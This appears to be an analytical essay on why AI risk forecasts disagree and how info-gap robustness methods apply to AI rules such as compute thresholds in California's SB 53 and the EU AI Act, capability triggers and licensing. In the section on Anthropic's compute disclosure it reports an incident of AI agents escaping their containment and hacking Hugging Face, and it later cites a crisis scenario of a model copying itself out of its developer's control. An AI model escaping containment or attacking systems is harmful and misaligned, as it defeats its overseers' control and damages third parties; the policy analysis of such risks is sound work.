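Better measurements may reduce disagreement less than one would expect. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability still disagree about what follows from them. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much progress would accelerate in each of several hypothetical situations.

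People's beliefs about AI also tend to be correlated. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 also predicted higher scores on near-term tests. Someone could instead expect fast progress on tests but think the tests leave out the hardest parts of human work. An analyst who lets errors in estimates of pace, test scores and risk vary independently would include many combinations that few forecasters believe.

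The two clusters are groups of theories rather than groups of people, and each forecaster divides belief between them in different proportions. Erdil gives the explosion Kokotajlo describes a real chance, and Kokotajlo has considerable doubts about it. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence ran from 2027 at the 10th percentile to 2195 at the 90th.

This suggests treating the weight on rapid progress, w, as the uncertain quantity instead of the risk itself. On the LEAP medians for 2050, and again ignoring moderate progress, the risk is (1 + 4w) per cent, which is 1.8 per cent if w is 0.2 and 3 per cent if w is 0.5. The rapid scenario isn't the same as Erdil's intelligence explosion, but the calculation shows that a disagreement about pace of roughly this size need not double the risk. Such a disagreement can't explain a gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent, so people who are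 that far apart must also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be once it existed.

### Answers depend on the question

AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and others how likely humans' "inability to control" advanced AI was to cause it. The second outcome looks like a special case of the first, so its probability should be no higher. Yet the median answer was 5 per cent for the first question and 10 per cent for the second. Wording had an even larger effect on timelines. Researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of automating every occupation by 2116.

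That change of wording alone doubles the estimate from 5 to 10 per cent, which is a proportional error of 1 for an info-gap analyst who starts from 5 per cent. A policy that is acceptable at 5 per cent but fails at 10 per cent would therefore pass or fail depending on which version of the question the analyst used.

A survey's topic can also affect who takes part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to join the 2023 survey because many of its questions seemed to come from an existential-risk perspective. If others refused for the same reason, the sample would lean towards people who take the risk seriously, though nobody knows by how much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that critics have underrated the method, partly because the 2022 write-up was so terse.

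Definitions of the harm differ even more than the wording. In the adversarial collaboration, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. The ratio between the two groups' medians was therefore 32, down from about 167 for existential catastrophe. Neither question covers a future in which AI takes control but keeps most people alive, which some worried forecasters consider the most likely bad outcome.

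Estimates for lower thresholds of harm can be hard to reconcile. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe within five years. The study defined catastrophe as over a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars of losses or civilisation-scale intangible harm. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent or more. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a harm event by 2050 and, if one occurred, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. That makes about 16 per cent by 2031, even though LEAP used the same financial threshold and a far lower one for deaths. The 85 per cent is too high because the kinds of risk overlap, and intangible harm explains some of the remaining gap. But a regulator could easily pick whichever figure suited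 a policy it already liked.

The Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly described the answers to one of its survey questions as probabilities. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. Someone certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose rapid, and would answer 25 per cent for that option. The institute corrected the mistake after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed it out.

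The dates of a forecast can also change when people repeat it. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10 per cent "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such figures, but restates this one as a forecast for 2030. Anyone debating the nominal estimate should first check that it refers to the same harm and the same years as the critical requirement.

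### How accurate have the forecasters been?

A regulator might try to choose between the camps by asking which has predicted better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were clear by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both groups badly underestimated AI in mathematics. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025.

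The experts scored better on that question, but the result is little evidence about whether AI will kill people. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to learn from questions due to resolve by 2030 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk.

LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes. In 2025 they gave a 10 per cent chance to AI solving or substantially helping with a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and AI solved one in 2026. Events with a 10 per cent chance do happen, so this alone doesn't show that the experts forecast badly. In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4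 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI's abilities, as Epoch AI found on at least one test in 2025. Even so, their errors seem to be more often underestimates. An info-gap analyst can extend the uncertainty sets further in the direction of faster progress. But the analyst would do so because errors in that direction are more likely, and info-gap theory is supposed to work without such judgments.

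Forecasters also revise their estimates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks well-known forecasters. In 2023 and 2024, they mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates moved them later, and between January and April 2026, everyone who changed theirs moved them earlier again. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and judges none of them especially reliable.

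Forecasts from large panels are steadier. Over nine months, the experts in LEAP raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. About three-quarters of those who answered both times moved by no more than a point, while 15 per cent went up by more than that and 11 per cent went down by more. Sometimes the reasoning behind a forecast changes more than the forecast does. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasting model in 2026 and got only slightly earlier dates, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

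Past revisions give the analyst a rough idea of how much robustness is enough. Patel's estimate fell from the better part of a decade to about four years or less. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that AGI was three decades away, and now has a median of fourteen years for full automation, a similar but not identical event. Both roughly halved the time they expected to have. A safety policy with a robustness of 0.5, meaning that it fails if the available time is half the nominal estimate, could therefore fail after one ordinary revision.

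### What belongs at the centre?

An analyst who wants a single estimate from the adversarial collaboration might average the two medians, 20 and 0.12 per cent, and get about 10. With proportional errors, the set at a horizon of 0.9 runs from about 1 to 19 per cent, which excludes both medians. A policy could therefore have a seemingly high robustness of 0.9 and still fail at both. Moderate rules could easily do so if they cost too much when the danger is tiny and do too little when it is large. A geometric average gives about 1.5 per cent. The set then includes the sceptics' median at a horizon of 0.92 but doesn't include the concerned group's median until about 12.

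If the regulator thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, the average, 10 per cent, is the correct probability for calculating expected loss, even if nobody holds that estimate. But info-gap analysis depends on the values around its central estimate, and here those values fall in the gap between the camps.

An analyst who starts from one camp's median avoids the gap but sides with that camp. The distance between the two medians also depends on which one the analyst starts from, as it did with the regulator's two advisers. The horizon needed to reach the other camp's median is about 166 from the sceptics' figure and only 0.99 from the concerned group's.

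Averaging the inputs to a model causes a different problem. Suppose that each round of AI research produces r times as much progress as the round before, and that the first round produces one unit. Ten rounds then produce:

1 + r + r² + … + r⁹

A camp that thinks r is 0.5 expects about 2 units in total, while one that thinks r is 1.5 expects about 113. Averaging the two values of r gives 1, which implies a total of 10 units, but averaging the two totals gives about 58. Neither camp expects a total close to 10 or 58. An r of 1 is also exactly the boundary between research that dies out and research that keeps accelerating, so a slightly lower or higher value would lead to a very different future.

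None of this would matter much if the forecasters were like several people measuring the flow of one river with imperfect instruments. Their average would probably be more accurate than most of the individual estimates, and it would be natural to centre info-gap's nested sets on it. Some of the spread within LEAP presumably comes from this kind of error, especially among experts who share a view of how fast AI will improve.

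Where disagreement remains, the analyst should draw a separate family of sets around each camp's estimate, using that camp's own model, and report every policy's robustness in each family. If a policy has ample robustness in all of them, the camps don't have to agree on a central estimate. If light rules are more robust in one family and strict rules in another, the regulator can't choose by picking the larger figure, because a robustness of 2 covers risks up to 0.36 per cent when the estimate is 0.12 per cent, and up to 60 per cent when the estimate is 20 per cent.

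## What AI safety rules show about relying on an estimate

Legislators in Europe and California have already written laws that base how strictly an AI model is regulated on the amount of computing that goes into it. This makes sense only if that amount gives a good estimate of what the model can do, and by the end of 2026 the estimate had become much worse.

### Thresholds for training compute

Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

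California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers improve a model by rewarding good answers. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators wanted to cover the models most likely to cause a catastrophe without burdening small companies or weak systems.

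Regulators had good reasons to use compute. With a given training method, a model's prediction errors fall predictably as compute rises, and models that predict better usually do better at other tasks too. A company also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists instead of waiting to test the finished model.

The phrase "with a given training method" is the weak point, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, and that a fixed threshold can be expected to drift away from the capability it was meant to capture. The legal research group LawAI gave a similar warning in 2025, but it defended thresholds in general, pointing out that governments draw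 lines even though most of the characteristics they regulate vary continuously.

California's legislators knew about the problem but made the threshold hard to change. A California State Assembly analysis shows that they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state agency sends the Legislature annual recommendations, which the Legislature must pass a new law to adopt. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 40 per cent during a year's delay.

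### What Anthropic disclosed

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

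The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms rather than more compute. The figures also include compute used for reinforcement learning, as a LessWrong user points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), so the models fall below California's threshold as the law defines it.

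Two estimates were therefore wrong, one of how much compute a frontier model needs and one of how much the companies were using. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls guessing that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that some of them took less than 10²⁶. An outsider who had used that guess to check whether SB 53 covered these models would have concluded that they were well above its threshold.

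The gap in coverage matters more than it would in an ordinary safety law, because one of SB 53's main purposes is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk, so that later laws can be better informed. But if capable models fall below the line, the state learns less about the models it needs to understand. It may not learn that the line is in the wrong place unless a company volunteers the information, as Anthropic did.

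A 2026 incident seemed to show the same weakness. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish blames reliance on the compute line. That may be right, but a reporting threshold can also depend on the amount of harm done. If this one did, moving the compute line would not have helped. European law might not have done much better. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that regulators will need to interpret the EU's reporting duty in light of its purpose to keep such incidents from going unreported.

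### Would a wider margin have saved the threshold?

The compute line is easy to put in info-gap terms. Let E be the compute that a dangerous capability required when legislators wrote the law, and let e be the gain in training efficiency since then. The capability now requires E/e operations. A threshold T covers every model with that capability as long as E/e is above T. The nominal estimate of e is 1, meaning no change, and with proportional errors the robustness is:

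α̂ = E/T − 1

Nesov supposes, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods found since then make training about three times as efficient. If E is 3 × 10²⁶, California's line has a robustness of 2 and the European line has a robustness of 29. The efficiency gain alone would lower the requirement to about 10²⁶, leaving California's line with no margin.

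Researchers rarely forget how to train models efficiently, so we can expect e to keep rising. Even when robustness is as high as 29, it therefore makes more sense to ask how long a threshold will last than how large an error it tolerates. The table gives the answer for E = 3 × 10²⁶ at two rates of progress. The first is Reason Foundation's, and the second assumes that companies make a threefold gain like Nesov's every year.

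| Threshold | Efficiency gain it can absorb | Lifetime if efficiency doubles every 16 months | Lifetime if efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 3 times | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁵ | 30 times | 6.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 10²⁴ | 300 times | 11 years | 5.2 years |

Each tenfold cut in the threshold adds the same amount of time, about 4.4 years at the slower rate and 2.1 at the faster one. A wider margin would therefore have helped California only for a while, and how long depends on the rate of progress, which is one of the things forecasters disagree about most.

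Anthropic now favours the wider margin. According to IT之家, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This is some reason to take the recommendation seriously, since companies seldom ask for rules that would burden them more than their rivals. But it's unclear how many more Claude models the lower threshold would cover, because many of them used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations.

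The usual objection to a lower compute threshold is that it will soon cover many harmless models. This objection is much weaker in California, where the revenue test would still limit most duties to large companies. But the revenue test also lets a small company escape most of the law, however low the compute threshold is, even if it finds a very efficient training method and builds a dangerous model. The formula above can't show this problem because it has no variable for revenue.

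Legislators could also let the threshold fall automatically, as many governments adjust tax bands for inflation. Each year, an agency would estimate how much efficiency had improved and divide the threshold by that figure. Because the agency would measure progress afterwards, nobody would have to predict the rate of progress in 2025. However, the agency would need data that companies now keep secret, and a sudden improvement could still leave the threshold too high until the next yearly adjustment.

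The same problem affects proposals for international agreements to slow AI down. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If they need far more than today's models do, monitoring large clusters could still work for some time. This dispute is about E, and a wider margin protects against errors in E in the same way as errors in e.

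### Triggers based on measured results

A regulator can avoid estimating the link between compute and capability by measuring something closer to capability. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

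Loss reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so a loss limit would not go out of date as SB 53's threshold did. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which companies do after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. SB 53's threshold is better designed than a loss limit in this respect, because it counts the compute used for reinforcement learning.

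Companies could also manipulate the figure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still support loss limits as one measure among several, and think these limits are harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a definite number.

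Many companies already use triggers that are even closer to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a developer specifies in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model improves their success rate.

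Among the largest developers, Anthropic calls these triggers AI Safety Levels, OpenAI calls them High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits the developers' frameworks with firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and with naming who decides. Anthropic has also said that it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, so even a trigger based on measured results can depend partly on what competitors do.

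A capability trigger would have worked just as well after the efficiency gains of 2026 as before, because it applies however a model came to be dangerous. But it needs a reliable test, and tests have been getting less reliable. A recent METR headline describes abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Outsiders also find it hard to check the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of a risk report by Anthropic and noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal tests of AI research ability.

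The scores can be hard to interpret. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), gives results from a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8 per cent. A trigger at 52 per cent would have applied to Mythos Preview but not to Mythos 5, and whether that was sensible would depend on whether the 4.5-point gap reflects a real difference in ability. Delays in reporting are also a problem. The report appeared in August 2026 but covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi thinks a month is now quite a long delay. Earlier in the year, in a post on *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision about that model's safety level but thought the process behind such decisions was breaking down.

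Info-gap is better suited to a test score than to a compute threshold. The score measures the model itself, and testers can learn from experience how far off such scores tend to be. Suppose a company's safeguards are adequate for any true ability up to 60 points, and a new model scores 50. The safeguards remain adequate if the true ability is up to 20 per cent higher than the score, so their robustness is 0.2. If more thorough testing has often raised earlier models' scores by 30 per cent, the company should strengthen its safeguards before release. McCarthy accepted this modest use of info-gap, in which the analyst has a reasonable estimate and studies the errors around it. This use does not help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

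Anthropic has also proposed broader measurements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. These measurements could reveal sooner than a test of any one model that progress was speeding up. But they come from inside the company, so a regulator would have to rely on outside inspectors, whom Anthropic says it plans to admit.

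California may move in the same direction. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent testers examine models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations are not yet law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January. Until then SB 53 remains the state's main binding law on frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

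### Robustness methods in AI policy

Nobody seems to have published a full info-gap analysis of an AI safety policy. Ben-Haim's discussion of AI in the control of nuclear weapons comes fairly close, but it uses verbal proxies for robustness instead of calculating it. The method therefore has no track record in AI policy, good or bad, and anyone who recommends it has to argue from its use in conservation, engineering and water planning.

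RDM has a little more support. Mengesha argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and barely cover how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Policies that depend on a forecast tend to fail either because the parties can't agree on one and do nothing, or because they agree on one and are unprepared when it turns out to be wrong. Mengesha recommends RDM instead, and cites a 2025 study that used it to evaluate British state support for nuclear power. But Mengesha doesn't carry out an RDM analysis for AI, so there is no evidence about which AI policies would do well in one.

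The paper's more original proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. AI developers, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario that concerned them. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a developer expecting a cloud provider to shut down a system when the provider has no plan to do so.

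As with RDM, parties who disagree about probabilities can take part, because nobody has to say how likely a scenario is. But they might spend very different amounts on preparing for it. Mengesha wants to give them incentives to prepare properly. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

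Mengesha acknowledges that the registry could fail in several ways. The scenarios could be too narrow to include the crisis that happens, or so broad that preparing for them is pointless. Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and then feel safer than they are. Companies could lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. RDM users face the same difficulty when they choose which futures to test. Mengesha's answer is an independent panel with rotating members, which would probably help with lobbying but not with the failure to imagine important scenarios.

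Mengesha also reports experiments by researchers studying climate agreements, in which a group of players had to invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When the players were uncertain where the catastrophic threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. If AI companies behave similarly, a clear limit has some value even when it is slightly wrong, because each company can see whether the others are keeping to it. A regulator who replaced the limit of 10²⁶ operations with a wide range might represent the uncertainty more honestly but get less cooperation. It would be better to publish one definite limit, set with a generous margin, and announce in advance when it will be reviewed.

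The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They also warn against compromising between opposed views of AI, since a policy that helps if one side is right may do harm if the other is. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for instance, could create single points of failure. They would rather have governments strengthen defences that are useful whichever side is right, such as cybersecurity, and improve their ability to detect harm and recover from it.

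This is robust satisficing in spirit, though without an info-gap calculation. Better cyber defences are worth having whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.12 per cent or 20 per cent, so the sceptics and the concerned forecasters could both support them. The two groups would still disagree about whether such measures are enough. Resilience depends on a society surviving the first failure and learning from it, and the concerned group worries mainly about failures that would leave nobody to learn from them. Mengesha, who also wants more spending on resilience, concedes that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk.

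Resilience is also hard to fund, because its benefits are spread across society while the costs fall on the companies that slow down or keep emergency capacity in reserve. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the job to others, and Mengesha expects companies to supply too little resilience unless governments step in. A government that did so would have to divide its spending between resilience and prevention, so its advisers' estimates of the risk would matter again.

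## One AI licensing decision worked by all three methods

No published info-gap analysis of an AI safety policy was available, so this section compares the methods using an invented case. A government is choosing between three ways of regulating the most capable AI models. Under light rules, developers only have to publish their safety plans. Under staged licensing, they need a licence for each release, with harder tests for more capable models. Under strict licensing, they also need permission before training starts.

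Let u be the chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade if the government makes no new rules. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units. Light rules cause almost no loss themselves and don't reduce the risk. Staged licensing causes a loss of 2 units, mostly through delayed or abandoned products, and removes 60 per cent of the risk. Strict licensing causes a loss of 6 units and removes 90 per cent of the risk. The expected losses are therefore 100u for light rules, 2 + 40u for staged licensing and 6 + 10u for strict licensing. None of these figures comes from evidence, and different figures could change the answer.

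| Policy | Loss if u is 3% | Loss if u is 10% | Loss if u is 20% | Loss if u is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Staged licensing | 3.2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Strict licensing | 6.3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The government has an optimistic adviser, who puts u at 3 per cent, and a pessimistic one, who puts it at 20 per cent. Someone who trusted a single estimate would choose light rules if u were below 3.3 per cent, staged licensing between 3.3 and 13.3 per cent, and strict licensing above that. So the optimist would choose light rules, by a margin of only 0.2 units, and the pessimist would choose strict licensing.

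### A ceiling on losses

Suppose the critical requirement is an expected loss of at most 10. Light rules meet it if u is at most 10 per cent, staged licensing if u is at most 20 per cent, and strict licensing if u is at most 40 per cent. A different loss ceiling would change these limits.

| Ceiling on expected loss | Light rules hold up to | Staged licensing holds up to | Strict licensing holds up to |
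|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2.5% | never holds |
| 7 | 7% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

All three policies fail only when u is too high, so the most robust policy is the one with the highest limit, whatever estimate the analyst starts from. With a ceiling of 10, an info-gap analysis ranks strict licensing first for both advisers, even if they still disagree about u.

They may start disagreeing instead about the ceiling, the highest expected loss they will accept. Light rules rank first if the ceiling is below 3.33, staged licensing if it is between 3.33 and 7.33, and strict licensing if it is higher. As in the herd inspection problem, a lower ceiling leads to weaker precautions. An adviser who wants strict licensing should therefore argue for accepting a higher expected loss, which would look odd in a public hearing because people would expect that argument from someone who wants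 weaker rules.

Ben-Haim works through a problem of the same form, in which one of two models is right and the decision maker has only a hunch about which, such as "2 to 1 for model A". The expected loss of each option changes linearly with the probability of model A. In his numerical example, the hunch gives model A a 30 per cent chance. The option with the lowest predicted loss, 2.33, is the most robust only when the ceiling is below about 2.6. Above that, an option with a predicted loss of 2.42 tolerates a larger error.

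The licensing example also meets the conditions of Ben-Haim's theorem on when robustness is a guide to the chance of success. Here u is the risk without new rules, so the government's choice of policy can't change it, and all the losses rise with it. The more robust policy is therefore at least as likely to keep the expected loss under the ceiling.

But a ranking that doesn't use the estimate can also leave out good evidence. A third adviser might put u at one in a thousand. With a ceiling of 10, info-gap still ranks strict licensing first, and this adviser would give up 6 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.1. Light rules would meet the ceiling even if u were a hundred times the estimate, a margin most people would consider safe enough. Ben-Haim (2010) leaves the question "how robust is robust enough?" to the user's judgment. The user can answer it only by considering how good the estimate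 is, so the estimate still affects the decision, though not the ranking.

### When the estimate cannot change the ranking

A short proof shows exactly when a dispute about ũ is harmless. Let A(q) be the set of all values of u at which option q meets the critical requirement. (Ben-Haim uses the same set to define an option's probability of success.) Suppose option 2 is acceptable wherever option 1 is. Then option 2 is at least as robust, for every nominal estimate and every family of nested sets:

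if A(q₁) ⊆ A(q₂), then α̂(q₁) ≤ α̂(q₂)

1. Choose any estimate ũ and any nested family, and use the same family for both options. Take any horizon α at which option 1 is sure to meet the requirement. This means that the whole of U(α, ũ) lies inside A(q₁).
2. Since A(q₁) lies inside A(q₂), so does U(α, ũ). Option 2 is therefore also sure to meet the requirement at that horizon.
3. Option 2 thus survives every horizon that option 1 survives, so its largest horizon cannot be smaller. If option 1 fails even at ũ, its robustness is zero, and option 2's cannot be lower than that.

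The proof also holds if u stands for several uncertain quantities or a whole curve, and it doesn't require losses to rise steadily. The same containment makes option 2 at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution, as long as the choice of option doesn't change the distribution.

If neither set contains the other, the estimate can decide the ranking. There is then some value of u at which only option 1 is acceptable, and an analyst who takes that value as ũ gives option 2 a robustness of zero. An analyst who starts from a value that suits only option 2 gets the opposite result. (Values on the very edge of a range are an exception, because both options then score zero.)

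With a ceiling of 10, the acceptable ranges for the three policies are 0 to 10, 0 to 20 and 0 to 40 per cent. Each range contains the one before it, so neither the estimate nor the way the analyst measures errors can reverse the ranking. A regulator can check whether the ranges nest this way before asking anyone for an estimate.

### A limit on regret

When u is small, strict licensing always meets the ceiling of 10, because its expected loss stays between 6 and 10. A government that worries about needless regulation as well as catastrophe might instead limit regret, the amount by which a policy's expected loss exceeds that of the best available policy. Suppose the limit is 3. If u is 1 per cent, light rules have an expected loss of 1 and strict licensing 6.1, so strict licensing fails with a regret of 5.1. If u is 30 per cent, strict licensing is best with an expected loss of 9, and staged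 licensing fails with a regret of 5.

| Policy | Regret is at most 3 when u is between |
|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 and 8.3% |
| Staged licensing | 0 and 23.3% |
| Strict licensing | 3.3% and 100% |

Staged licensing is acceptable wherever light rules are, so the government can drop light rules without assuming anything about u. But staged licensing fails when the danger is high, and strict licensing fails when it is low. Neither is acceptable everywhere the other is, so the government can't drop either one in the same way.

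A similar change could happen in Ben-Haim's example of driving to an airport. Being early is inconvenient but being late is terrible, so a departure time fails only if the journey takes too long, and leaving earlier is always more robust. A traveller who also refused to wait at the gate for more than two hours could fail by leaving too early, and would then need a decent estimate of the journey time.

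If an info-gap analysis starts from the optimist's estimate of 3 per cent, staged licensing is the most robust policy. Strict licensing has a regret of 3.3, so it fails even if the estimate is correct. If the analysis starts from the pessimist's 20 per cent, staged licensing fails once the estimate is off by 3.3 percentage points, while strict licensing can tolerate an error of 16.7. The analysis therefore favours staged licensing for the optimist and strict licensing for the pessimist, so the two advisers still disagree.

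### The scale of error

The advisers might compromise on an estimate of 10 per cent, at which both licensing policies are acceptable. The most robust policy then depends on how the analyst measures error. Staged licensing fails if u rises above 23.3 per cent, and strict licensing fails if u falls below 3.3 per cent. If error is measured in percentage points, staged licensing is more robust, because its limit is 13.3 points from the estimate and the limit for strict licensing is only 6.7 points away. If error is measured as a ratio, so that the nested sets run from ũ/k to kũ, strict licensing is more robust, because u must shrink by a factor of 3 to reach the lower limit but grow by a factor of only 2.33 to reach the upper one.

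Ben-Haim's paper uses a third scale for an uncertain probability. The sets grow downward from the estimate towards 0 and upward towards 1, and reach both ends when the horizon is 1:

U(α, ũ) = { u : (1 − α)ũ ≤ u ≤ ũ + (1 − ũ)α }

| How the analyst measures error | Robustness of staged licensing at 10% | Robustness of strict licensing at 10% | Strict licensing ranks first if the estimate is above |
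|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 13.3 | 6.7 | 13.3% |
| Ratio (k) | 2.33 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Share of the distance to 0 or 1 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 4.2% |

For any estimate between 4.2 and 13.3 per cent, the recommendation therefore depends on the scale. (Dividing the error by the estimate, as in the testing institute example, gives the same ranking as percentage points, because it divides both distances by the same number.)

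Info-gap theory does little to narrow the choice of set. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) lists several families, including energy-bound, envelope-bound and slope-bound sets, and notes that the selection depends on the problem and must satisfy few axioms. In the lecture *The Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2024) works out robustness for both fractional and ellipsoidal errors.

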